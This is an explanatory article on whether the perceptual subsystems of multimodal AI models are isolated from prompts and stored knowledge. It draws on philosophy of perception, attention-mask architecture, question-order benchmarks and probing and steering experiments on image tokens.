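# Whether perception in multimodal AI models can be isolated from goals and beliefs

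## What it would mean for perception to be isolated

A multimodal AI model accepts more than one kind of input, usually text together with images, sound or video. Its perceptual subsystem turns raw input into internal representations, which are long lists of numbers, or vectors. Perception would be isolated if this subsystem produced the same representation of a picture regardless of what the user wanted to know and what the rest of the model had learned about how the world usually looks. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about whether human vision is isolated in this way, and most of the vocabulary for describing the property comes from them.

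Isolation matters when people use a model to find out what is actually in a picture. An engineer who photographs a damaged part wants a description of that part, including its cracks, not of how such parts normally look. Isolation also has a drawback, because knowledge of what is likely can help a model make out a blurred image.

### The path of one picture and one question

Most open vision-language models have three main parts. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives full dimensions for one such model. The example here uses its 7-billion-parameter version, a 448-by-448-pixel photograph of a strawberry, and the question "What colour is the strawberry?"

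The photograph goes first to the vision encoder, the network that converts an image into vectors before the language model receives anything. The encoder divides the picture into 1,024 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and represents each patch as a vector of 1,280 numbers. It then passes these vectors through 32 layers that combine information across patches. In 28 of the layers, a patch's vector can draw only on patches within an eight-by-eight window, and in the other four it can draw on the whole picture. By the end, the vector for a patch of the fruit's skin can also carry information about the fruit around it.

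The projector, which the Qwen team calls a merger, then joins the vectors of each group of four neighbouring patches. A small two-layer network converts the result into a single vector of 3,584 numbers, the size that the language model uses for words. This turns the 1,024 patches into 256 image tokens, which are vectors that each stand for a small area of the picture and that the language model processes alongside the text.

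The third part is the language model itself, or language backbone. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes image vectors entering the backbone's context just as word vectors do. Each token, whether it represents a word or part of the strawberry image, has a running vector called its residual stream. The backbone's 28 layers read from this vector and add to it, one after another. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes how relevant the other tokens are to a given token, then adds a mixture of their contents to it, weighted by relevance. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, including "blue" and "red".

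The causal mask restricts this exchange of information by letting a token draw only on tokens that come before it in the sequence. Words before the picture can therefore alter the image tokens, which can in turn affect words after it, but no information passes in the other direction.

Other models use different parts but keep the same layout. LLaVA-1.5, an older model that *Counting Circuits* (2026) compares with two from the Qwen series, uses a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, as its encoder. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the image tokens in the first three layers of the backbone. Qwen3.5 learned from mixed text, images and video from the start, but according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) it still has a vision encoder whose tokens join the text tokens. In all of these designs,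 the encoder receives only pixels, and the user's question enters at the backbone.

### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the idea of isolated perception its standard form in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, describes the model of the mind behind it. Transducers such as the retina turn light or sound into signals. Input systems use those signals to build a representation of things in the world. Central systems then combine that representation with everything else the person knows to form beliefs. Fodor held that the input systems, but not the central systems, are modules.

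Whether this maps onto a vision encoder that feeds a language backbone depends on what a module is. Fodor described modules by nine features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains roughly as follows.

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system deals with a narrow subject matter, such as faces or colour. |
| Mandatory operation | The right stimulus starts it and it runs to the end. A speaker of English cannot hear English as mere noise. |
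| Limited central accessibility | The rest of the mind receives the result but not the steps that led to it. |
| Fast processing | It finishes in about half a second or less. |
| Informational encapsulation | While it processes its input, it cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind. |
| Shallow outputs | Its results are cheap to compute and fairly general: "dog" or "chair", but not "proton". |
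| Fixed neural architecture | Dedicated circuitry in a limited region of the brain carries it out. |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can remove it and spare the rest, as when a patient loses only the ability to recognise faces. |
| Characteristic development | It matures on much the same schedule in everyone, as first words do at around twelve months. |

A system counts as a module if it has most of these features to an interesting extent. Encapsulation is close to essential, partly because it helps explain the others. A system that consults little information can finish quickly and with little computation, and a system with no access to a person's wishes will run whether or not the person wants it to. Burnston and Cohen, in *Perceptual Integration, Modularity, and Cognitive Penetration*, quote a 2001 statement by Fodor that makes encapsulation, "however achieved", central to modularity.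 That qualification allows the concept to apply to AI, because we can ask which information an artificial network's parts can access even though the network has no brain regions or childhood development.

An encapsulated system can use information beyond its input, because Fodor allowed each module a private store of information. For example, a module that parses English sentences can use the grammar of English it contains, but not the listener's opinion of the speaker. So if a vision encoder's own weights encode the fact that strawberries are red, the encoder can use that fact without breaching encapsulation in Fodor's sense, whereas using the same fact from the language backbone would breach it.

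Experiments on speech show how hard it can be to tell whether a perceptual system is using its own stored information or information from outside it. When an experimenter replaces an *s* in "legislatures" with a cough, listeners report hearing the complete word. Their speech system might have supplied the sound from its own list of English words, which would leave encapsulation intact. But listeners also hear a cough followed by "eel is on the axle" as "wheel", and a cough followed by "eel is on the orange" as "peel". A word list alone can't explain why they hear one word rather than the other, so the rest of the sentence seems to have had an effect. The experiment works because the sound at the gap stays constant while the context changes. A test on an AI model can likewise present identical pixels in different surroundings.

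### The Müller-Lyer illusion

Fodor's favourite evidence for encapsulation was a drawing of two equal lines, one ending in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that splay outwards. The line with the splayed fins looks longer, even to people who have measured both lines and know they are equal.

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, quote the challenge that Fodor based on this in 1984. He asked why, if background belief shapes perception, this particular belief makes no difference to how the lines look, even though the viewer holds it firmly and has just checked it. His answer was that the visual system has no access to it. The argument is good for that belief and that drawing, but it cannot show that no belief ever affects vision, and Fodor's critics have looked for beliefs that do.

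The illusion also shows that isolation differs from accuracy. The visual system keeps misjudging the lengths because better information cannot reach it. A model that called a blue strawberry red because strawberries are usually red would make the opposite kind of mistake, in which general knowledge overrides evidence in the picture. Tests for isolation should therefore not use a model's error rate as the measure.

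### What counts as an influence on perception

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended a claim that was narrower than Fodor's and easier to test. He was arguing against the "New Look", a movement in psychology that began with a 1947 paper by Jerome Bruner and inspired about 300 experiments over the next decade. Those experiments seemed to show that needs and expectations affect vision itself. Hungry people were readier to see food, for example, and poor children overestimated the size of coins. In *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, Pylyshyn (1999) accepted that what people know affects what they believe they are looking at, but denied that it affects early vision, the stage that works out the three-dimensional shapes and surfaces of objects.

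He defines a system as cognitively penetrable if the function it computes is sensitive to a person's goals and beliefs "in a semantically coherent way", meaning that the change is logically related to the content of the belief. Telling someone that a drawing shows a duck would count as penetrating vision if it made the drawing look more duck-like. Turning up the gain on a feature detector would not count, even if a belief had prompted it. Nor would one part of vision affecting another, as when the interpretation of a whole figure changes how a fragment of it looks.

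That left two places where cognition could enter. A person can direct attention to a location or property before early vision begins, and has to identify what early vision represents after it ends. In Pylyshyn's example, recognising someone as Ms Jones requires both a visual representation of a woman and a judgement that she is Ms Jones, and anything one knows about Ms Jones's habits and whereabouts may affect that judgement. Whether effects of attention should count against isolation is disputed, and the same question arises when researchers give a model a goal and observe its image tokens.

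Cognitive penetration and failure of encapsulation are closely related, but a system can show the second without the first. In the McGurk effect, people watch a mouth form "ga" while a loudspeaker plays "ba", and they hear "da". Their hearing has drawn on vision, but perhaps not on their beliefs. If hearing is the system under test, it is not encapsulated, though it may still be impenetrable to belief. It may also be encapsulated if the system is instead defined as a single faculty for speech that uses both eyes and ears. Whether a model that processes video with sound is encapsulated likewise depends on which system is being tested.

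Whether perception is isolated therefore depends largely on where the perceptual subsystem ends, which philosophers never settled for people. Moore (1999), in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception*, objected that early vision is at best one component of perception, so Pylyshyn could be right about early vision and wrong about perception as a whole. Fodor let the visual module output everyday categories such as "dog", and Müller questioned why it should not also output "my king is in check". Burnston and Cohen add that interaction between perceptual processes refutes modularity only if the module boundaries are drawn tightly around each process.

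In a model such as Qwen2.5-VL, whether perception is isolated can depend on where we say perception ends. If it ends where the encoder's output leaves the projector, the prompt cannot influence it, because the model has no connection from the prompt back to those components. Perception is then isolated by construction, with nothing left to test while the model runs. If perception also includes what happens to the image tokens inside the backbone, its isolation is an open question. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) describes most earlier research as treating image tokens as "static repositories" from which the text tokens draw information, and presents evidence that a goal stated in the prompt changes the image tokens. A claim that a model's perception is isolated therefore means little unless the person making it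 specifies the boundary.

A second mistake is to treat an influence on what people report as an influence on what they perceive. In one study, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. The effort may have made the target look further away, or the target may have looked the same and people judged it to be further away because it had been hard to hit. The effect disappeared when other researchers told participants to go only by visual appearance, which favours the second explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this appeal to judgement as a standard reply to alleged cases of cognitive penetration.

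A language model's answer is a report in this sense. It comes at the end of a long computation, so it can change even if the representation of the picture does not. AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can copy the vectors for the image tokens at any layer and examine them directly, though working out what those vectors represent is harder.

### Influence in the moment and influence through learning

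The Müller-Lyer argument concerns what happens when a viewer learns a fact and looks again. It has much less bearing on how twenty years of visual experience might change perception. McCauley and Henrich (2006) distinguish these cases in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*. Synchronic penetration takes effect within a few seconds after a person gains new knowledge or experience, while diachronic penetration emerges only after weeks or more. They concede that the boundary is vague.

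Their evidence for a slow influence came from a 1966 comparison of the illusion across seventeen cultures by Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits. Susceptibility varied widely, and in some societies most people were virtually immune. McCauley and Henrich inferred that visual experience during the first two decades of life affects how the lines look. They added that this does not show that a belief can immediately change the illusion.

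Amir and Firestone reject the evidence from other cultures. They point out that the illusion appears in non-human animals, that it occurs by touch, and that people born blind experience it once surgeons restore their sight. These findings are hard to reconcile with a habit people acquire by living among square corners. Amir and Firestone also find the old field data inconsistent. In tests by W. H. R. Rivers at the start of the twentieth century, two forest-dwelling peoples in India showed a stronger illusion than English participants, although the later theory would predict a weaker one. The distinction between fast and slow influence does not depend on who is right about this case.

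The distinction is sharper for AI models than for people. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that fix how it transforms its input, and in ordinary use the weights then stay the same. An inference-time influence is an effect of the current prompt, or of stored knowledge, on perception while the model runs. A training-time influence is an effect of a training objective on the weights of the perceptual subsystem. Stored knowledge also comes from training, but its influence counts as inference-time because it acts from elsewhere in the model on the processing of a particular picture.

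Qwen2.5-VL shows that an encoder can be isolated from users' goals when the model is in use, even though its developers' goals could shape it during training. The encoder has no access to the prompt. The Qwen team first trained it on pictures and captions, then trained it jointly with the language model on about 2.6 trillion tokens of material that included visual question answering and tasks for software agents. Throughout that joint phase, the training signal from the language model's errors could pass back into the encoder and adjust it. The team froze the encoder only in the final stages, when it tuned the model on instructions and human preferences.

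### Four questions and a blue strawberry

Suppose someone has recoloured the strawberry in the photograph so that it is plainly blue, and the model answers "red" when asked for its colour. This could happen in at least four ways, and each corresponds to a different question about isolation.

A stated goal might change how a model represents an image. Suppose a prompt asks the model to find fruit ripe enough for jam, then presents the picture. Attention heads in the backbone could carry that goal into the image tokens, shifting tokens that would represent blue under a neutral instruction towards red, the colour of a ripe strawberry. This is the closest parallel to the New Look psychologists' belief that hunger changes what people see. Researchers can test for it by holding the picture fixed, varying the goal, and comparing the image tokens.

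*Does stored knowledge change the representation?* In an image of a blue strawberry, some image tokens carry the strawberry's outline and seeds. The backbone associates strawberries with red, and over successive layers that association could displace blue in the image tokens themselves. The error would then appear under every prompt, so varying the goal would not reveal it. A better test is to compare the strawberry with an object that has no usual colour, such as a plastic cup in the same blue. If the cup's blue survives through the layers and the strawberry's fades, stored knowledge is the likely cause.

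A belief or goal may change only the model's report and leave its perception intact. The image tokens may represent the strawberry as blue from the first layer of the backbone to the last. But the answer forms at the final position in the sequence, where "strawberry" and "colour" in the question both favour the word "red" and may outweigh what the attention heads bring across from the picture. The answer is then wrong even though perception is fully isolated. Throwing the heavy ball probably also changed what people reported rather than what they saw. A goal can have the same effect, for instance if the user has made it clear that they hope the fruit is ripe.

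*Did the training objective shape the weights?* Recording the colour of strawberries does little to help an encoder learn to match pictures with captions, because the shape already predicts the colour. The encoder might therefore record the colour faintly or not at all. If it didn't record the colour, the blue of a blue strawberry would be missing from the vectors before the backbone received them, so the prompt could not be responsible. By Fodor's standard such an encoder may still be perfectly encapsulated, since it uses only its own store of information. To attribute the loss to the objective, a researcher would have to compare encoders that differ in their training objective and in as little else as possible, because a single encoder that misses the blue might just be a poor one.

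The model answers "red" in every case, so questioning it about strawberries cannot show which one has occurred. Its internal representations can instead be checked in the order the image is processed. If the encoder's output does not distinguish the blue strawberry from a red one, the fault lies in the encoder and its training. If the difference is present at first but fades from the image tokens as they pass through the backbone, the comparisons between goals and between objects can separate the effect of the prompt from that of stored knowledge. If the image tokens still represent blue at the last layer, the error arose elsewhere. More than one of these can be true of the same model. Even when a model answers "blue", its image tokens may have shifted towards red, but not far enough to change the answer.

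## Tracing how text can reach the image representation

A test for isolation starts with the model's architecture, which shows which pieces of text are connected to the image tokens. A connection makes influence possible, though the trained model may make little use of it. The experiments then need to cover only these connections.

### Picture first or question first

In most open models, the causal mask determines which text can affect the image representation. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025) write the mask as a table of numbers that the model adds to its relevance scores in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*. The entry for token *i* drawing on token *j* is 0 if *j* comes no later than *i*, and minus infinity otherwise. The model then exponentiates the scores to turn them into weights, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a later token contributes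 nothing to an earlier one.

Suppose the strawberry prompt opens with 20 tokens of system text, which are the developer's standing instructions. The picture's 256 image tokens follow at positions 21 to 276, and the question comes after them. In the first layer, the last image token can draw on positions 1 to 276, and earlier image tokens can draw on fewer. None of those positions holds any part of the question, so their vectors contain no information from it when the first layer finishes. The image tokens can draw only on these vectors in the second layer, and the same reasoning applies to every layer up to the 28th. The other operations in a layer work on one token at a time, so they can't carry information from the question to the image tokens. The image tokens are therefore identical whether the question is about colour or ripeness, and nothing the model writes in its answer can change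 them.

If the question comes before the image, the mask entries for attention from image tokens to question tokens become 0. Image tokens can then take in content from the question in the first layer and pass it to later image tokens in later layers. How much they take in depends on the trained weights.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, checked both cases on Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model a photograph of a living room and asked either what sport was on the television or what the cat was doing. They compared the image tokens under the two questions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. When the picture came first, the similarity was 1.000 at every layer. When the question came first, it fell with depth, to 0.825 at the last layer.

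Even when the picture comes before the question, text can still reach the image representation from the system text. According to *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025), training sequences typically run from system text to image to instruction. If a developer writes "users want to know which fruit is ready to pick" in the system text, that goal comes before every picture.

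### Masks that admit later text

A tester can't assume that a model's mask is causal throughout. *BlindSight* (2025) notes that developers have no standard for masking the image part of a prompt, and that only some models use causal masks there.

In one common variation, image tokens can draw on each other in both directions, but the causal rule still applies to everything else. The first patch of the strawberry can therefore draw on the last one. Gemma 3, Google's open model, works this way, as does the modified LLaVA model in *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026). The image tokens still draw only on image tokens and earlier text, so a question placed after the picture cannot affect them.

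A prefix mask goes further by letting every input token draw on every other, and it applies the causal rule only to the model's response. PaliGemma, an earlier Google model, uses such a mask. A current example is LoopVL (Qian, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which places a header, the image and the instruction in a single two-way prefix. The image tokens can therefore draw on the instruction even when it comes after the image. LoopVL also runs its two 16-layer stacks repeatedly, making 128 layer passes per prompt, and each pass is another opportunity for the instruction to alter the image tokens. Its vision encoder stays frozen and never receives the instruction.

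The mask is not part of a model's weights, so the people running a model can change it. Pei and colleagues let the image tokens in models trained with a causal mask draw on later text, without retraining the models. Accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, rose from 32.0% to 38.5%. A tester therefore has to read the code that runs the model as well as the paper that introduced it. The two-question comparison on the living room photograph is a useful check on that reading. If two different questions after the picture produce different image tokens at any layer, text can reach the image representation.

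### Vision fed into the language layers

Some models keep visual features out of the token sequence. In Flamingo, an influential example, extra layers inside the language model let each word draw on a fixed set of visual features, a mechanism called cross-attention. *LaVi* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a lighter connection. Language models rescale and shift their vectors at several points in each layer, and LaVi adjusts both amounts according to the picture.

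In both designs the stored visual features are the same at every layer and under every prompt, since information passes from them to the words and never back. But the text does affect what information the words receive from those features. LaVi's default version computes a separate relevance-weighted mixture of the visual features for each text token, so "colour" and "ripe" can receive different information from the same image of a strawberry. Perception is isolated from the text if it ends at the stored features, but not if it includes these mixtures, which depend on the text by design.

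A model can also combine the two approaches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) points out that many models place image tokens in the sequence and add cross-attention in some of the layers. A tester who checks only the cross-attention would miss the image tokens in the sequence, which earlier text can still alter.

### Encoders that take the instruction

Several recent vision encoders receive the user's question as well as the pixels. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Meta, called TIE. A separate text model turns the question into vectors, which join the image patches inside the encoder. In every layer, information can pass from the question's vectors to the patches, but not back.

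*iGVLM* (2026) compresses the instruction into one vector and uses it to adjust the normalisation step in every block of a CLIP encoder, leaving the encoder's original weights unchanged. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) trains an encoder whose output depends on a written instruction. This encoder needs no language model when in use. In the older InstructBLIP, the instruction enters one step later, in the module that connects the encoder to the language model.

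The order of the prompt makes no difference to these encoders, because the question reaches the patches before the backbone assembles any sequence. A tester therefore also has to check whether the encoder's output changes when the picture stays fixed and the question changes. Giving TIE the same generic query for every picture closes this path, and its developers report that it still performs well that way. Developers adopt such encoders because they expect the question's influence on the image representation to improve answers.

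### Models without a separate encoder

A growing family of models has no vision encoder. These models convert each patch of pixels into a vector in one lightweight step and pass it straight to the backbone. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces the family from Fuyu in 2023 through EVE and NEO to its own model, NEO-ov, which handles single images, sets of images and video.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared models with and without an encoder at 11 sizes. In the encoder-free models, image tokens within a picture could attend to each other in both directions, and attention was causal everywhere else. A question after the picture therefore could not affect the image tokens, as in Gemma 3. The image tokens moved away from their starting values much earlier in the backbone than in the models with an encoder, which suggests that the first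 layers had taken over the encoder's work. Unlike in Gemma 3, text before the picture can reach the image tokens in the layers that seem to do this work.

In Qwen2.5-VL, 32 encoder layers process the image before its tokens are combined with a goal in the system text. In an encoder-free model, the goal is available while the model is still working out edges and shapes. Text can influence every stage of that model's image processing except the initial conversion of patches, and if the model converts each patch separately, that stage can't represent anything larger than a patch. It is therefore true, but almost uninformative, to say that such a model's perception is isolated up to the backbone.

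Encoder-free designs may become more common. Chen and colleagues found that these designs needed more computation than designs with encoders to reach the same performance on multimodal data at every size tested, but that the gap shrank as models grew. Extrapolating beyond the range they measured, they predict that the two designs would perform equally well at around 10²² training operations, roughly a thousandth of what recent flagship models use. They predict that encoder-free designs would catch up considerably later on captioning and reading text in images, which depend most on perception.

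The table lists the paths for a single picture. "Open" means the text can alter the image representation, even if only slightly.

| Design | Text before the picture | Text after the picture | Where text first enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder, causal mask (Qwen3-VL) | Open | Closed | First backbone layer |
| Separate encoder, two-way attention within the picture (Gemma 3) | Open | Closed | First backbone layer |
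| Separate encoder, prefix mask (PaliGemma, LoopVL) | Open | Open to the instruction, closed to the response | Backbone |
| Visual features outside the token sequence (Flamingo, LaVi) | Closed | Closed | Never enters the stored features, but affects what words take from them |
| Instruction enters the connecting module (InstructBLIP) | Open to the instruction | Open to the instruction | Between encoder and backbone |
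| Instruction enters the encoder (TIE, iGVLM) | Open to the instruction | Open to the instruction | Inside the encoder |
| No encoder, two-way attention within the picture (Chen and colleagues' models) | Open | Closed | First layer, alongside early visual processing |

### How far the image tokens move

Abhinandan and colleagues also measured how much text changes the image tokens through the open path in Qwen3-VL-8B. They used pictures from NaturalBench, a set of hard questions about natural images, and compared the image tokens at layer 18 with those from the same picture without text. The average similarity was 0.91 when the question came after the picture and 0.86 when it came before. With the question first, similarity fell to 0.62 in the most affected patches.

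The similarity was 0.91, rather than the 1 expected from the derivation when the question follows the picture, because system text came before the picture in both conditions. This text was two sentences introducing a chat between a curious user and a helpful assistant. When the researchers moved the picture to the very start, the similarity was exactly 1.000.

So nearly two-thirds of the average departure from the baseline occurred without any question in front of the picture. A tester who compared the question-first tokens only with the picture alone would attribute the whole departure to the question. Even the remainder may not come from the question's meaning, because any additional text might shift the tokens. In the living room example, the shifts from the two questions were more than 90% alike. The right comparison for a goal is therefore another goal in the same position.

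The researchers then put the question both before and after the picture. The image tokens were identical to those produced with the question only before it, because the mask stops image tokens from attending to later text. The second copy could affect the answer but not the representation of the picture, which makes it useful for separating the two.

### What question order does to accuracy

Putting the question first usually makes a model's answers worse, though it should improve them if knowing the question helped the model look in the right place. NaturalBench groups its picture-question pairs in fours, and a model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four correctly. Abhinandan and colleagues report these percentages of groups correct.

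| Model | Question first | Question last | Question on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2 | 27.7 | 19.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6 | 35.5 | 36.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2 | 22.6 | 25.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 scored zero with the question first because it answered "Yes" to everything. Only Gemma 3 showed no significant difference between the two orders. It is the largest of the five models and the only one with two-way attention within the picture, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these explains the result.

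For Qwen3-VL, the last column shows that the accuracy lost with an early question must have come from how the model used the question when forming its answer, not from damaged perception. Repeating the question after the image raises accuracy from 27.0 to 35.0%, although the image tokens are the same as when the question stands only in front. A second experiment on 250 yes-or-no items supports this. Preventing the answer position from drawing directly on the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points when the question came last. It made almost no difference when the question came first, because the model was barely using the question when it answered, with hundreds of image tokens in between.

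The result for Qwen2.5-VL is less clear. Repeating the question recovered only about half of the loss. The remaining gap of 8.6 points could come from some harm to the image tokens themselves, or equally from an unfamiliar prompt format.

Other researchers find the same pattern. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on three benchmarks, and every model scored higher on every benchmark with the picture first, by 6 to 26 points. Zhang (2026), in *Where the Image Sits*, tested seven open models with the picture in four different positions in multiple-choice prompts. Average accuracy was 70.8% with the picture at the start and 70.9% with a general instruction before it. It fell to 67.4% when the question also preceded the picture, and to 52.2% when the answer options did too. Moving the picture from the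 start to the end changed 41% of the models' choices. The size of the loss varied widely by dataset, and on satellite photographs the four Qwen models did slightly better with the picture last.

These figures matter when comparing models, because an unreported choice of order can change results by more than the difference between two models. Like other error rates, they provide little evidence about whether perception is isolated.

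### Conversations and agents

Putting the picture before the question keeps text from influencing only the first picture's representation in a conversation. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a strawberry and asks whether it is ripe enough for jam, and the model answers that it is a good deep red. The user then sends a second photograph and asks, "What colour is this one?" The second picture comes before its own question but after the first question and answer, so under a causal mask its image tokens can draw on both the goal of making jam and the word "red". The first picture's tokens do not change, so if the user sent the same photograph twice, the model could represent it in two different ways.

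Software agents normally receive text before images. An agent is given its task before it takes its first screenshot, and later screenshots usually follow its own notes as well. If the agent has written that it submitted a form successfully, that claim comes before the screenshot needed to check it. If the agent can crop or zoom, its goal also influences which pixels reach the encoder, and no mask controls that path.

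Some developers of robot models want the goal to influence how the model represents the image. *FoMoVLA* (2026) describes a model that places the instruction before the camera image so that its visual representations depend on the task. *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026) gets a similar effect by putting the image and instruction in a prefix where each can attend to the other.

A test that shows one picture at the start of an empty conversation therefore doesn't cover how most agents work. The tester has to place the picture where it would appear in use, after a realistic history, and can then compare its image tokens with those from the same picture at the start of a fresh context.

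### Closed models

All of this requires access to the model's code and internal vectors. Abhinandan and colleagues tested only open models, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. With a closed model, outsiders can't read the mask or find out whether the encoder receives the question. They may not know the true order of the prompt either, because the company can insert its own system text or rearrange what the user sends.

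Outside testers can still swap the order of picture and question and see whether the answers change, but neither result shows whether the question affected the image representation. Qwen3-VL's answers improved when the question appeared a second time, even though its image tokens stayed the same. Gemma 3's accuracy hardly depended on order, although its mask lets image tokens attend to an earlier question. A claim of isolation for a closed model therefore depends on the developer disclosing the mask, the order in which the service assembles a prompt, and ideally a comparison of image tokens under two different questions.

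## Testing whether a stated goal changes the image representation

Similarity scores measure how much the text before a picture changes its image tokens, but not what the change represents. The same amount of change could mark the strawberry as the object the user cares about, weaken the representation of its colour, or record only that some text came first. To tell these apart, researchers keep the picture fixed and change only the goal stated before it. The goal must come first because a causal mask prevents later text from affecting the image tokens. Researchers then try to infer the goal from the image tokens alone. If they succeed, they alter those tokens to see whether the model's answer changes.

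Song and colleagues carried out this whole procedure on two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and published the results in August 2026.

### Finding the goal in the image tokens

Each picture in their first experiment contained three simple objects, such as a red heart, a green triangle and a blue cross. The researchers used six colours and six shapes, and no two objects in a picture had the same colour or shape. Each object covered a four-by-four block of image tokens, so the researchers knew which 16 vectors belonged to it. The prompt before the picture set one of three tasks, and the task determined which objects were relevant.

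| Task | Example prompt | Relevant object |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | "How many shapes are red in the image?" | Any red object |
| Yes/no | "Is there a circle shape in the image?" | Any circle |
| Spatial | "What shapes are above the green square?" | The object above the square |

To test whether the image tokens contained information about this relevance, the researchers trained linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in its input by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Each probe took an object's 16 vectors as input and classified the object as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and task on 1,000 images, with the two classes balanced so that guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers of the backbone and peaked in the middle to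 late layers.

In Qwen2.5-VL, the probe takes 16 vectors of 3,584 numbers each, or 57,344 inputs. A classifier with that many weights can pick up accidental patterns in 1,000 images, so the researchers ran controls. They kept the pictures and labels but replaced the goal with an empty string, a caption listing the three objects in the picture, or a caption listing three objects that were not there. Accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. So the probe could not predict the labels from the pictures alone, and text that only described objects did not produce the effect.

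None of the control prompts mentions just one of the objects without setting a task. In the counting and yes/no tasks, the prompt names the colour or shape of the relevant object, so the probe might be detecting that an object matches an earlier word, whether or not that word was part of a goal. The probe also succeeded on the spatial task, which is better evidence because "above the green square" doesn't specify the relevant object's own colour or shape. The model has to combine the prompt with the layout of the picture to identify that object.

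### Changing the tokens to change the answer

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers built steering vectors, which are directions they could add to or subtract from image tokens. To make one, they ran the model on each picture twice, with different prompts. A red heart is relevant to "How many shapes are red?" but not to "How many shapes are blue?", so the difference between its tokens in the two runs comes entirely from the prompt. Averaging these differences over many pictures removes most of what is specific to hearts or to red. If *h* is the vector of an image token and *r* is the average difference, scaled to length 1, the edit replaces *h* with *h* + α*r*. A positive α should mark an object as relevant, and a negative α should remove the mark.

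The researchers tested the edits on 1,000 examples the model had answered correctly. In the counting task, they tried to change an answer of one to zero or two. In the yes/no task, they tried to reverse the answer. In the spatial task, they subtracted the vector from the object the prompt described and added it to another, to make the model name the second object. Steering Qwen2.5-VL succeeded in about 60% of counting examples and nearly all examples in the other two tasks. Random vectors of the same length consistently did worse.

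A vector built from one task usually worked on the others, which suggests that the model marks relevance in a similar way across tasks. But vectors from the spatial task did not transfer well to counting. Together with the lower success rate on counting, this suggests that counting also depends on something else, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

The vectors also carried over from coloured shapes to photographs. The researchers selected 100 everyday scenes from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each scene had at most four objects, all of different kinds. In one example, the researchers asked the model for all objects to the left of a bottle. When they moved the mark from the correct object to a wine glass, the model answered "wine glass". On photographs, vectors from a different task worked less well than vectors from the same task, but far better than random ones.

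InternVL3 gave similar results overall, but the evidence that it has a general mark of relevance is weaker. For Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers had included prompts with a negation, such as "How many not circle shapes?", which names circles but makes them irrelevant. InternVL3's counting and yes/no vectors worked poorly when such prompts were included, so the researchers left those prompts out. The remaining prompts always name the property that makes an object relevant, so these two vectors may partly represent a match with a word in the prompt.

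### Amplifying shape or colour

Marking an object as relevant need not change how the model represents the object itself. To look for such a change, Song and colleagues measured how strongly an object's tokens represented each colour and shape. For red, they averaged the vectors of all red objects and subtracted the average for all objects. They did this separately for each of the 16 positions in an object's block and scaled the result to length 1. An object's score for red is then

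score(red) = (1/16) Σ *h*ᵢ · *v*ᵢ(red),

where *h*ᵢ is the object's vector at position *i* and *v*ᵢ(red) is the direction for red there. The directions came from 1,000 images with no text before them, so no prompt had influenced them.

Colour is already easy to decode from the image tokens before they enter the backbone. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports probes that identified six colours from the projector's output with at least 99.6% accuracy on new images, in models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. A prompt about colour can therefore only strengthen, weaken or distort a signal that the image tokens already carry.

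Song and colleagues compared the instruction "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" with the same instruction about colour, and compared both with a plain description of the picture. The shape instruction raised each object's score for its own shape and barely affected its score for colour. The colour instruction had the opposite effect, but the change was smaller.

When Song and colleagues compared the two instructions directly, the shape instruction raised a square's score for "square" and lowered its scores for shapes that were not in the picture. They interpret this as active suppression, but amplification alone could produce the same pattern. Because they measured every shape relative to the average, a square's six shape scores add up to roughly zero. A square that scores 1.0 for "square" therefore scores about −0.2 for each of the other five shapes. If the model multiplies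 the whole shape signal by 1.5, these scores become 1.5 and −0.3, so the correct score rises and the others fall without a separate suppression step.

The amplification also occurred when the prompt did not mention shape or colour. When two objects overlapped, asking the model to describe the one in front strengthened the representation of that object's colour and shape, and asking about the one behind did the same for the back object. Scores for absent colours and shapes stayed near zero. In the spatial task, the relevant object's colour and shape became stronger in the late layers, several layers after the probes could first identify that object as relevant. Song and colleagues propose that the model first identifies the relevant object and then sharpens its attributes.

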